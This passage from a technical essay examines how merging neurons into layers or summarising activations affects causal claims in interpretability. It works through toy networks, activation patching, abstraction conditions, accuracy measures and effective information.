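Much of the research on cluster graphs is about whether an effect is identifiable, meaning that someone who knows the graph can calculate the effect of an intervention from passive observations alone. Grouping variables can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. With the full graph of the lisinopril example, the data scientist can adjust for blood pressure and medication history. With the four background variables in one cluster, they can no longer make that adjustment, but they can still calculate the effect through sleep quality, which the drug affects and which affects the risk of stroke. If they instead group sleep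 quality with blood pressure, and age with other illnesses, the effect is no longer identifiable.

Anand and colleagues prove that an effect identifiable in the cluster graph is identifiable in every compatible finer graph. If the effect is not identifiable in the cluster graph, their result implies only that it is not identifiable in some compatible finer graph, which may not be the true one. Nykänen and colleagues give sufficient conditions for it to be unidentifiable in the true graph as well. One of these is that the group is coherent and no unrecorded cause affects both a member of the group and a variable outside it. Any effect between variables outside the group is then identifiable after merging if and only if it was identifiable before.

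A fully connected hidden layer meets that condition in theory, since a researcher can record every cause of its activations. However, the proofs assume that every combination of values has a positive probability. A deterministic network violates this assumption. In the two-path network, for example, $g_1$ always equals $h_1$ unless a researcher intervenes. Identifiability also matters less when a researcher can set a neuron's value and run the network again. The result about false paths concerns only the graph, so it applies to networks without the positive-probability assumption.

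Anand and colleagues exclude groupings that create cycles. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) extends the causal calculus to arbitrary groupings. This extension would cover the crossed groups $\{h_1, g_2\}$ and $\{g_1, h_2\}$, but grouping neurons by layer never requires it.

### Interventions on part of a layer

The layer-level model has no hard intervention that sets $h_1$ to 0 while $h_2$ still responds to $x_2$. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) likewise defines an intervention on a cluster as setting all its members at once. Anand and colleagues prove that a causal model over clusters can match the fine model on every counterfactual about whole clusters, but their theorem does not cover counterfactuals about single members. *Identifying macro causal effects in a C DMG over ADMGs* calls the effects of whole clusters on whole clusters macro effects, and those between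 individual variables micro effects.

There are 1,023 ways to choose one or more neurons to fix in a layer of ten, but once the neurons are merged, the only option is to fix all ten.

It may seem that we can imitate the missing experiment by setting $H$ to 0 in the first entry and to the present value of $h_2$ in the second. On the input $(3, 2)$ this means setting $H$ to $(0, 2)$, and the output is $-2$, as it should be. On other inputs the same intervention gives the wrong output:

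| Input | Output with $h_1$ set to 0 | Output with $H$ set to $(0, 2)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(3, 2)$ | $-2$ | $-2$ |
| $(3, 5)$ | $-5$ | $-2$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $0$ | $-2$ |

Fixing $h_1$ removes only the arrow from $x_1$, but fixing $H$ also removes the arrow from $x_2$, so the output no longer depends on the input.

We could read $h_2$ in every run and choose a new vector for $H$ each time. This amounts to a soft intervention that replaces the function $H = (x_1, x_2)$ with $H = (0, x_2)$. The layer-level model can represent the experiment if it allows soft interventions. But to write the new function, we have to treat the entries of $H$ separately, which the merge was supposed to make unnecessary.

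Even this substitute works only because neurons in the same layer do not feed each other. Suppose we group $h_1$ and $g_1$ into $A$, as in the graph with two visible paths. On the input $(3, 2)$, the value of $A$ is $(3, 3)$. If we set the first entry to 0 and leave the second at 3, the output stays at 1. But if we set $h_1$ to 0 in the original network, $g_1$ also becomes 0 and the output falls to $-2$. To imitate an intervention on part of a block of layers, we therefore have to recalculate the rest of the block.

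Merging neurons into layers is a particular problem for activation patching. In a plain layered network, where no connection skips a layer, the activations of one layer determine everything after it. Copying an entire layer from another run therefore always gives that run's output. For example, the two-path network outputs 2 on the input $(3, 1)$ and 1 on $(5, 4)$. If we copy all of $H$ or all of $G$ from the second run into the first, the output is 1 in both cases, so we cannot learn what one layer contributes that the other does not. We can learn this by patching only $h_1$, because that combines values from both runs.

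### Effects along single paths

A path-specific effect is the change that reaches the output along one path while every other path carries its original value. It can reveal influences that a total effect conceals. Consider a variant of the two-path network with different connections between the hidden layers:

$$g_1 = h_1 + h_2, \quad g_2 = h_1, \quad y = g_1 - g_2$$

On the input $(3, 2)$ the values are $g_1 = 5$, $g_2 = 3$ and $y = 2$. Raising $h_1$ from 3 to 4 raises both $g_1$ and $g_2$ by 1 and leaves the output at 2, so the total effect of $h_1$ is 0. The path-specific effects are $+1$ through $g_1$, since the output rises to 3 if the change reaches only $g_1$, and $-1$ through $g_2$, since the output falls to 1 if the change reaches only $g_2$.

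The layer-level graph has one path, $H \to G \to y$. To isolate the path through $g_1$, we have to send the new value of $h_1$ to $g_1$ and its old value to $g_2$. The layer-level graph cannot represent this, because its single arrow from $H$ to $G$ carries the whole vector $H$ to the whole vector $G$. Setting $G$ to $(6, 3)$ would reproduce the result on this input, but on other inputs it would fail in the same way as setting $H$ to $(0, 2)$.

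The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. If a network has $L$ fully connected hidden layers of $n$ neurons each, $n^L$ paths run from each input to each output. Three layers of ten neurons give 1,000 paths, and merging the neurons in each layer into one variable leaves a single path.

### Cancellation within a layer

Whole-layer ablation is an intervention that the layer-level model does allow, and both models predict the same result. The result can still give a poor idea of what the neurons do. The two-path network outputs 0 on the input $(3, 3)$:

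| Ablation on input $(3, 3)$ | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set $h_1$ to 0 | $-3$ | $-3$ |
| Set $h_2$ to 0 | $3$ | $+3$ |
| Set both to 0 | $0$ | $0$ |

The whole-layer result is correct, since removing the layer makes no difference on this input. The individual neurons still have large effects, but these are opposite, and ablating the layer measures only their sum. On the input $(3, 2)$, the individual effects are $-3$ and $+2$, so the effect of the layer is $-1$.

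Effects add up like this only when everything downstream is linear. If the output were the larger of $h_1$ and $h_2$, it would be 3 on the input $(3, 3)$. Setting just one neuron to 0 would leave the output at 3, because the other neuron would still be 3, while setting both to 0 would lower it to 0. Whole-layer ablation would then detect an effect that single-neuron ablation misses, and neither test can replace the other.

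Cancellation may matter even if exact cancellation is rare. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a similar issue with faithfulness, where researchers often treat violations as negligible because almost no choice of parameters makes two effects cancel exactly. But it also cites 2013 work by Uhler and colleagues, which found that violations are a much bigger problem than this suggests when data are limited and statistical tests have a margin of error.

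Near-cancellation is also a problem for ablation experiments, even though a network's activations contain no measurement error. Suppose we draw $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 10. Setting $h_1$ to 0 changes the output by 5 on average. Setting the whole layer to 0 changes it by less than 1 on 19% of inputs, so a researcher who ignores effects smaller than 1 would dismiss the layer on those inputs.

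Averaging over inputs can cause further cancellation. On $(3, 2)$ the effect of setting the layer to 0 is $-1$, and on $(2, 3)$ it is $+1$, so the average is 0. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this, but not the cancellation between neurons, which happens within each run. Because the two-path network was built by hand, it shows that measuring a whole layer can miss large effects, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

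### How much of the detail is recoverable

Merging neurons removes some causal relations from the graph, but a researcher who knows the network's functions can still recover them. A variable merge is reversible, and the function from $H$ to $G$ still specifies how each entry of $G$ depends on each entry of $H$. To find out whether $h_1$ feeds $g_2$, we can compare $G$ under $H = (0, 2)$ and $H = (3, 2)$ and see whether the second entry changes. The data scientist with the lisinopril data can't make this kind of comparison, so the uncertainty in their cluster graph reflects what they don't know about the causal relations.

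But recovering the detail in this way means treating individual activations as variables again. The reply therefore supports the layer-level model as a complete record of the calculation, but not conclusions drawn from the layer-level graph or from a list of whole-layer ablation scores. Someone who sees only a score of 0 for $H$ on the input $(3, 3)$ cannot tell that it is the sum of $-3$ and $+3$.

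Another reply is that in a dense network, every neuron in one layer has a weight for every neuron in the next, and ordinary training is unlikely to leave any of these weights at exactly zero. If none is zero, the fully connected pattern is the only realistic one of the $2^{n^2} - 1$, so the single arrow from $H$ to $G$ hides very little about which connections exist, though it does hide how strong they are. Fully connected layers are also coherent, so merging them creates no false paths. The reply is weaker for pruned networks, in which many weights have been set to zero, and for architectures that leave out connections by design.

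Strength can matter as much as presence, though. Suppose we replace the missing connections in the two-path network with very weak ones:

$$g_1 = h_1 + 0.001\,h_2, \quad g_2 = h_2 + 0.001\,h_1$$

Every connection now exists, so the layer-level graph no longer shows a false path. But $x_1$ affects $g_1$ a thousand times as strongly as it affects $g_2$, and for most purposes the network still has two separate paths. The cancellation also remains. On the input $(3, 3)$ the output is still 0, and setting the whole layer to 0 still changes nothing, while setting $h_1$ alone to 0 changes the output by $-2.997$. In the merged model, $h_1$ still cannot be set separately.

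A researcher could restore the two visible paths by ignoring all weights below some threshold, such as 0.01. That would be harmless here, but not in general. If a neuron receives 1,000 connections of strength 0.001 from neurons that all rise together by 1, it also rises by 1, but the thresholded graph would show no connection to it.

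## Summarising a layer by fewer values

Ignoring weak connections simplifies a network's graph but leaves its variables unchanged. In a language model, a merged layer can be a vector of thousands of numbers, which is too long for anyone to read, so researchers often replace it with something shorter. They may record the sum of its entries, its projection onto a direction (a weighted sum of the entries), a category such as "plural noun", or the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each of these is a value merge, which can't be undone, unlike merging neurons into a layer.

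Discarding values sometimes improves a causal claim. The published version of *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger et al., 2025) repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" is harmless because both have the same effect on the bird.

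It is often less clear whether a merge is harmless. *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives the example of a food scientist who replaces the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its calories, $4C + 9F + 4P$. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein both become 20 calories. Merging them is harmless only if they have the same effect on a diner's body mass index.

### When two values may count as one

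The abstract invariance condition makes this requirement general. Let $\tau$ be the map from fine states to coarse states, and let $\tau_C$ be its part for a group of variables $C$. Write $F_C(v, u)$ for the values that the functions in $C$ produce when their parents have the values in the fine state $v$ and the outside variables have the values $u$. The condition is that, for all $v$, $v'$, $u$ and $C$,

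$$\tau(v) = \tau(v') \;\Rightarrow\; \tau_C(F_C(v, u)) = \tau_C(F_C(v', u))$$

Two fine states may share a coarse state only if they have the same downstream effects at the coarser level. Their effects may still differ in details that the coarse model discards later in the network. In a plain layered network, this means each layer's summary must determine the next layer's summary. If we merge neurons into layers and discard nothing, the condition holds automatically, because no two fine states share a coarse state.

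The two-path network, whose output is $h_1 - h_2$, violates the condition if we summarise each hidden layer by its sum. The hidden values $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ both have the sum 5, but the output is 1 for the first and $-1$ for the second, so setting the sum to 5 has no single effect on the output. Checking the summary of $H$ only against the summary of $G$ would miss this, because $G$ copies $H$ and the two sums are always equal.

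The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is also a single number, and it meets the condition. It gives $(3, 2)$ and $(5, 4)$ the same value, but both produce an output of 1. *Neural Causal Abstractions* fixes the cholesterol example in the same way. In its simplified model, LDL and HDL are each high or low, and heart disease has a probability of 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. Subtracting HDL from LDL distinguishes high LDL with low HDL from the reverse, and merges only "both high" with "both low", which carry the same risk.

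Whether a summary is safe depends on everything that later variables compute from the layer. Suppose we add a second output to the two-path network, equal to $g_1 + g_2$. The difference is no longer enough, because $(3, 2)$ and $(5, 4)$ have the same difference but give second outputs of 5 and 9. We would need both the sum and the difference, which together determine $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the summary would discard nothing.

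*Neural Causal Abstractions* proves that, for a given choice of groups and summaries, there is a coarse model that matches the fine one on every observation, intervention and counterfactual if and only if the fine model, or another model with all the same probabilities, meets the condition.

This condition is difficult to meet in practice. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, observe that people who compress data usually assume the condition without checking it, and that the assumption fails whenever the lost information matters downstream. In most sciences nobody knows the true functions, so nobody can verify the condition. It is easier to check in a trained network, because the functions are known and a single pair of activation vectors, such as $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, can refute a proposed summary. Confirming a summary is harder, because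 the condition covers every pair that shares a value.

### Treating the lost detail as chance

Xia and Bareinboim propose projected abstractions for summaries that violate the condition, in which the coarse model treats the lost detail as random. Their running example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but 0.1 under plan 2. A data scientist wants to record only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, which merges plans 1 and 2 even though their approval rates are very different.

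Their construction splits the plan variable into two parts. The data scientist keeps one part, whether the plan is "cheap" or "expensive", and discards the other, the choice between plans 1 and 2. The discarded part becomes an outside variable with its own probability distribution. The function for claim approval takes both parts as inputs, so it can still compute the same values as before.

A hard intervention on the summary then corresponds to a soft intervention on the fine variable. To set the plan to "cheap" is to draw one of the cheap plans at random. The theory allows many distributions for this draw. Xia and Bareinboim recommend the one in which each fine value $x$ keeps the probability it normally has, given the summary value $x_H$ and the values $pa$ of the variable's parents:

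$$P(\sigma = x) = P(x \mid \tau(x) = x_H,\ pa)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the value drawn, and the formula leaves out a correction for hidden common causes.

The parent in the example is the company. Company 1 sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so four in five of its cheap plans are plan 1. Setting the plan to "cheap" for its customers gives an approval rate of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Company 2 has the opposite proportions, so its rate is 0.26. If we instead drew the two cheap plans equally often, both companies would have a rate of 0.5, which does not match the actual rate among cheap-plan customers at either company.

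With these numbers, the graph also has to change. In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still matters after we fix the plan at "cheap", because it affects how likely each of the two cheap plans is. The coarse graph therefore needs a new arrow from company to approval. Unlike merging neurons, which hides the arrows between them, discarding values can require arrows that the fine graph doesn't have.

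Xia and Bareinboim give further rules for cases where a summarised variable has several effects. The two-path network shows why they are needed. Suppose we keep $g_1$ and $g_2$ as separate variables but summarise $H$ by its sum, and a sum of 5 comes only from $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, equally often. When we set the sum to 5, $g_1$ is 3 or 2 at random, and so is $g_2$. If the coarse model drew them independently, half the time they would be equal and the output would be 0. The real network never gives 0 for these pairs, because $g_1$ and $g_2$ get their values from the same pair. The coarse graph therefore has to show the detail lost in the sum as a hidden common cause of $g_1$ and $g_2$.

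Unlike in the insurance example, the recommended distribution can be undefined for a neural network. If the coarse model keeps the inputs, they determine the hidden pair completely. On the input $(7, 1)$ the sum is always 8, so no pair with a sum of 5 occurs, and the formula gives no probabilities for setting the sum to 5. We can avoid this by leaving the inputs out of the coarse model. The sum then has no parents, and the probability of each pair is its overall frequency among cases with that sum.

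If $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ are equally frequent, setting the sum to 5 gives an average output of 0. If $(3, 2)$ makes up 90% of the cases and $(2, 3)$ makes up 10%, the average is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If we reverse the proportions, it is $-0.8$. The network has the same weights in all three cases. Setting $H$ itself to $(3, 2)$ gives an output of 1 whatever the data are, but the effect of setting the sum depends on the distribution of inputs. Two researchers who study the same network on different texts could therefore both measure correctly and report opposite effects for the same summary.

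Xia and Bareinboim prove that their construction gives a coarse model that agrees with the fine one on every question that can be put in coarse terms. This guarantee is limited because the construction also defines what those questions mean. "What happens if we set the sum to 5?" becomes a question about an average over the pairs that usually have that sum. The coarse model gives the correct average, but it doesn't give the result for any particular pair. The theory also assumes that variables have finitely many values. Computers store activations with finite precision, but a layer still has far too many possible values to list.

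### Experiments with images

Xia and Bareinboim tested the theory on coloured versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one experiment, the digit affects the image and the image determines a label for its colour. The coarse model records only whether the image is light or dark. They trained three generative models to estimate how likely each label is for a given digit when the shade is set. The model with the ordinary cluster graph did not learn the correct answer, but the model with the added arrow did, and its error fell as the number of samples grew. The third model worked on the full images. Its error also fell with more samples but stayed higher, which they attribute to the larger number of dimensions.

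In another experiment, digit and colour both affect the image, and they are correlated, so that zeros are usually red and fives are usually cyan. Xia and Bareinboim asked each method for three kinds of picture:

- zeros as they occur in the data, which should be red
- zeros produced by setting the digit to 0, which should come in all colours
- images of a five as they would have looked if the digit had been 0, which should be cyan zeros

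A generative model without causal structure reproduced only the first kind. An earlier causal method by the same researchers reproduced all three reasonably well with a summary of 16 numbers per image. It failed with a single bit, which was enough for the projected method.

One bit can't store a picture, so the method draws the missing detail from a distribution it has learned. The result is a plausible image with the right digit and colour rather than the original image. This is useful for generating samples, but less useful for explaining why a network gave a particular output for a particular input, because the explanation may depend on the randomly drawn detail. The comparison also relies on sample images, with no error score for how well each method reproduced the three kinds.

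### One bit for the maximum network

Geiger and colleagues' network for the larger of two positive numbers ends with a value merge that shows how easily a summary can look exact. Before that step, the model computes

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$$

where $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The last step replaces the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ with one bit $b$, which records whether the first input is larger. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* sets $b$ to 1 if $y_1 \ge 0$. Since a ReLU output is never negative, that would make $b$ always 1, so the rule only works with a strict inequality, $y_1 > 0$. The output then becomes

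$$z = b\,x_1 + (1 - b)\,x_2$$

On the input $(3, 5)$, $y_1$ is 0, so $b$ is 0 and the output is 5. On $(5, 3)$, $y_1$ is 2, so $b$ is 1 and the output is 5. If the inputs are equal, $b$ is 0 and the output is $x_2$. The one-bit model gives the maximum for every pair of positive inputs. It is much easier to understand than the original because it compares two numbers and outputs the larger one.

However, Geiger and colleagues describe the result as a constructive abstraction, which has to be right under interventions on the hidden layer as well. Suppose we hold the inputs at $(3, 5)$ and set the hidden pair by hand:

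| Hidden pair | Output before the last merge | Bit | Output of the one-bit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(7, 0)$ | $7.5$ | 1 | $3$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $4.5$ | 1 | $3$ |

Both pairs have the same bit but different outputs, so the last step violates the abstract invariance condition. Neither output is 3, and no other pair would give 3, because the two inputs alone contribute 4 to the output and activations that can't be negative can only add to that.

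Both pairs could come up in ordinary activation patching, since the network reaches $(7, 0)$ on the input $(10, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$ on $(4, 3)$. Narrowing down which pairs count as a bit of 1 would not repair the model. For the output to equal $x_1$, the sum $y_1 + y_2$ must equal $x_1 - x_2$, and no fixed pair satisfies this for all inputs. The one-bit model is exact for changes of input because the network then computes the hidden pair from the current inputs. An intervention on the hidden layer sets the pair separately, so it may no longer fit them.

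A slightly longer summary, the single number $d = y_1 + y_2$, solves the problem, because the output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(d + x_1 + x_2)$ for every hidden pair. The sum of two activations is a perfect summary in this network because the next step adds them, but it fails in the two-path network, where the next step subtracts them.

The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that a coarse model can be inadequate even if it is right on every input we care about. Its example is a model that is exact as long as two binary inputs are equal. On the input $(1, 0)$, this model predicts the coarse state $(0, 0, 0)$, but the true one is $(0, 1, 1)$. The post argues that interpretability should describe how a network computes its outputs, in the hope of predicting what it will do on other inputs, and agreement on the original inputs doesn't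 establish that a model does this. The one-bit maximum model has a milder form of the same weakness. It correctly describes what the network computes, but the network adds a distance to a sum rather than holding a bit that selects one of the inputs.

### Grading an inexact summary

Few summaries of trained networks will be exact, so researchers need ways to describe how accurate they are. One way is to identify which kinds of question the coarse model answers correctly. *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives an invented example in which patients may take two doses of a cancer drug. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both, and the drug works only for them. Among patients who take both doses, 85.3% recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50% would. A coarse model with just two variables, full treatment and recovery, can match all the observed frequencies and still predict 85.3%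 recovery when everyone has to take both. It is an abstraction of the fine model for observations but not for interventions. Similarly, the one-bit maximum model is an abstraction only for questions about inputs.

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by measuring distance instead. For an inexact coarse model $\mathcal{M}^*$, they measure how far its state after an intervention is from the translated state of the fine model $\mathcal{M}$:

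$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_i)),\ \text{Solve}(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

Despite its name, $\text{Sim}$ is a distance between coarse states. $P$ is a distribution over the interventions we expect, and $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic such as the average. The coarse model counts as an approximate abstraction if the result is below a chosen threshold. Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter version in 2019 that uses the largest distance over all interventions.

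Their example is a model that adds whole numbers, with a coarse model that uses only multiples of ten. If we round down, $7 + 5$ becomes $0 + 0 = 0$ in the coarse model, while the true sum, 12, rounds down to 10. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so the average error is 4.5. A researcher who needs a guarantee for every case would have to report the largest error, which is 10.

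Interchange intervention accuracy, a special case suited to activation patching, is the proportion of cases in which the fine model and the coarse model give the same output after the same patch. If every patched value comes from the run's own input, the patch changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

We can compute these measures for the one-bit maximum model on the inputs $(3, 5)$, $(5, 3)$, $(4, 9)$ and $(9, 4)$. Patching the hidden pair from each input into the run on each input gives 16 cases. The model agrees with the network in the 4 cases where an input is patched into itself, so its ordinary accuracy is 100%. It disagrees in the other 12, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 25%. For example, patching the hidden pair from $(4, 9)$ into the run on $(3, 5)$ gives 6.5 in the network and 5 in the one-bit model. The average error over all 16 cases is about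 2.1 and the largest is 5. The model that records $d$ instead of a bit matches the network in all 16.

All of these scores depend on the choice of tests. If 99% of the interventions in $P$ only change the input, the average error of the one-bit model falls almost to zero, while the largest error stays at 5. Interchange intervention accuracy uses only hidden values that some input produces, so it never tests a pair such as $(4, 1)$, in which both neurons are active. This restriction is reasonable for explaining a network's normal behaviour, but it leaves untested any interventions that push activations outside their usual range. Because the measure counts a near miss as a failure, it works best when outputs are categories, such as the next word.

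### Inconsistency and information loss

A coarse model can also score well because it keeps very little information. If it records every output as the same value, its predictions always match, and its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) therefore measures inconsistency and information loss separately. Inconsistency is the gap between the coarse model's prediction and the summarised outcome of the fine model. Information loss is the gap between the fine model's outcome and what we can reconstruct from the coarse prediction. The paper compares probability distributions, but a small example with plain distances shows how the two measures differ.

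Suppose the hidden layer of the two-path network takes four values equally often. Model A summarises the layer by its sum and predicts the output as a number. Since $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ have the same sum, A predicts 0 for both, halfway between the true outputs. Model B also uses the sum, but it predicts only whether the output is at least 5. We convert B's answer to a number by taking the midpoint of the outputs that share that answer.

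| Hidden pair | Sum | True output | A's prediction | B's prediction | Number reconstructed from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(3, 2)$ | 5 | $1$ | $0$ | no | $0$ |
| $(2, 3)$ | 5 | $-1$ | $0$ | no | $0$ |
| $(8, 2)$ | 10 | $6$ | $6$ | yes | $11$ |
| $(20, 4)$ | 24 | $16$ | $16$ | yes | $11$ |

Model A is wrong by 1 in two cases out of four, so its average inconsistency is 0.5. Its information loss is also 0.5, because it predicts the output as a number and nothing has to be reconstructed. Model B's answers are always right, so its inconsistency is 0, but the reconstructed numbers are off by 1, 1, 5 and 5, so its average information loss is 3. Model B avoids inconsistency by making the output too vague to contradict. Model A keeps most of the information that B loses, but it can be wrong when the sum is ambiguous.

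The trade-off arises because the sum is a poor summary for this network. If we record the difference $h_1 - h_2$ instead, the coarse model uses only one number for the layer and predicts all four outputs exactly, so both measures are 0. We still cannot recover the hidden pair, since a difference of 1 could come from $(3, 2)$, $(5, 4)$ or any other pair with $h_1 = h_2 + 1$.

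## Measuring causal information in neurons and in layers

Information loss compares a coarse model with a fine one. A related approach measures, in bits, how strongly one set of variables affects another within a single model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Because single neurons and whole layers are scored in the same unit, we can compare a layer's score with the sum of its neurons' scores, and the two often differ.

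### Effective information

Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information in 2003 to measure how one part of a system affects another. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, adapted it to neural networks. If layer $L_1$ feeds layer $L_2$, its effective information is

$$EI = I(L_1; L_2) \mid do(L_1 = H^{\max})$$

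The intervention $do(L_1 = H^{\max})$ sets every neuron in $L_1$ at random, independently of the others, with all values equally likely. $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing $L_1$ reduces our uncertainty about $L_2$:

$$I(L_1; L_2) = H(L_2) - H(L_2 \mid L_1), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

On ordinary inputs, two neurons can share information merely because both respond to the same word. Setting $L_1$ to random noise rules this out, because nothing in the network determines the noise, so any information $L_2$ shares with it must be an effect of $L_1$.

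Suppose the hidden neurons in the two-path network take only the values 0 and 1. The network is deterministic, so $H(L_2 \mid L_1)$ is zero and the effective information is the entropy of the effect. The second hidden layer copies the first, so it takes each of the four pairs of values equally often, and the effective information from $H$ to $G$ is 2 bits. The output $g_1 - g_2$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the effective information from $G$ to the output is 1.5 bits.

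Mattsson and colleagues also measured the effective information of single connections with different weights. A weight near zero transmits little. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1, a very large weight also transmits little, because almost every input pushes the output close to 1. Effective information peaks at a weight of $e$ (about 2.7) for the sigmoid and at 1 for ReLU, so by this measure the largest weight in a layer is not necessarily its strongest causal connection.

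### Adding up the connections

There are two ways to compare a layer with its individual connections. Sensitivity randomises one neuron at a time, treats each connection as if it were the only one, and adds up the results:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \sum_{i \in L_1,\, j \in L_2} I(i; j) \mid do(i = H^{\max})$$

Degeneracy is sensitivity minus effective information. It is meant to capture what the layer loses because its connections overlap.

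The other sum, $EI_{parts}$, covers the same pairs of neurons but randomises the whole of $L_1$ at once:

$$EI_{parts} = \sum_{i \in L_1,\, j \in L_2} I(i; j) \mid do(L_1 = H^{\max})$$

Subtracting $EI_{parts}$ from $EI$ gives the gap between the layer's joint effect and its neurons' individual effects.

The two sums can be very different. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No single ReLU neuron can compute it, but the maximum network contains two neurons whose sum is the distance between the inputs, which equals XOR when each input is 0 or 1. If both inputs are random, each carries 0 bits about the output on its own and the pair carries 1 bit, as Varley and Hoel (2021) point out in *Emergence as the conversion of information*. But if we hold one input fixed and randomise the other, the output changes whenever the randomised input does, which gives 1 bit for each input.

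The table compares XOR with three other cases, all with inputs of 0 and 1 and all figures in bits:

| Connections | $EI$ | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | $EI_{parts}$ | $EI - EI_{parts}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two inputs, each copied to its own output | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First input minus second | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| XOR of two inputs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One input copied to two outputs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | $-1$ |

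In the last row, both connections carry the same bit, so they add up to 2 bits while the layer carries only 1. Measuring neuron by neuron can therefore miss information that a layer carries, as with XOR when both inputs are random, or count it twice, as with copying.

Mattsson and colleagues plot layers on a "causal plane" with sensitivity on one axis and degeneracy on the other. XOR and copying are very different operations, but they have the same position on this plane and differ only in the last column. Degeneracy can also be misleading. Mattsson and colleagues describe it as a measure of how hard it is to work out the noise from the layer's output, but in copying, either output reveals the input perfectly. They also state that $EI$ and $EI_{parts}$ are equal whenever each neuron receives only one connection, but this is true only if each neuron also sends no more than one.

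A layer's effective information also doesn't determine which neurons are connected. If we swap the connections between the hidden layers of the two-path network, the effective information from $H$ to $G$ is still 2 bits, but the scores of the individual connections change.

### Experiments on small networks

Mattsson and colleagues tracked these quantities as small sigmoid networks learned two standard tasks, Iris and MNIST. The Iris network, which identified a flower's species from four measurements, had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons, and the MNIST network had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5. To make MNIST small enough, the researchers shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 5 by 5 and removed the digits 5 to 9. They trained each network three times from different starting weights, and measured effective information by injecting ten million samples of noise into a layer and sorting the activations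 into bins.

Effective information changed most when the network's error was falling fastest. It was mostly flat later in training, when the networks were overfitting and their performance on training and test data had diverged. In many hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy later. The MNIST layers moved further across the causal plane than the Iris layers, and $EI - EI_{parts}$ was higher for MNIST. Versions with ReLU and tanh neurons gave broadly similar results.

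Mattsson and colleagues suggest that layers specialise to suit the task and that this may help networks generalise to new data. Their experiments support this only weakly. With three runs per task, the match between effective information and learning is judged by eye from the curves, and the two sets of networks differed in size as well as in task.

They also trained one MNIST network with a hidden layer removed and another with several redundant layers added, and both matched the original's accuracy. The redundant layers hardly moved on the causal plane. That doesn't mean they could be deleted from the trained network, because in a plain layered network everything the output receives passes through every layer.

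Mattsson and colleagues deliberately chose noise over real inputs. They argue that performance on unfamiliar data must depend on something that stays the same when the data change, and a measure based on a dataset changes with the dataset. But independent noise puts layers into states that no input produces. In the maximum network, noise would make $y_1$ and $y_2$ both positive almost every time, which no input does, so the resulting figure would mostly describe how the network behaves in states that never occur.

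Layer size is the main practical limit. With eight bins per neuron, a layer of six neurons has $8^6$, or 262,144, possible states, and two such layers have about 69 billion joint states. Mattsson and colleagues found that ten million samples were enough for the estimate to settle in layers up to six neurons wide. A layer of 100 neurons would have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states. $EI_{parts}$, the sum over connections, is much easier to estimate because it needs only one pair of neurons at a time, and they computed it for two layers of 30. In a large network, researchers can therefore estimate $EI_{parts}$ but not the joint figure that describes the layer as a whole.

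Later researchers mostly avoided the joint calculation. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) builds on the 2020 study to decide which neurons to remove from a network. It injects noise only at the network's input, draws that noise from a bell curve to resemble real data more closely, and combines the scores of each neuron's connections into one score. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) replaces the bins with a formula. It treats the network's output as the centre of a bell curve whose width is the prediction error, then estimates the causal information from the network's derivatives. This works in higher dimensions, but the result depends on the assumed error.

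*Shannon observables* (2025) introduces measures of redundancy and vulnerability designed to scale better. It applies them to an MNIST network with five hidden layers, three of which have only five neurons each, and again sorts activations into eight levels. The measurements come from the training data rather than injected noise, so they describe shared information and not necessarily causal effects. Nobody appears to have computed the original joint measure for a large language model.

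### When a coarser description scores higher

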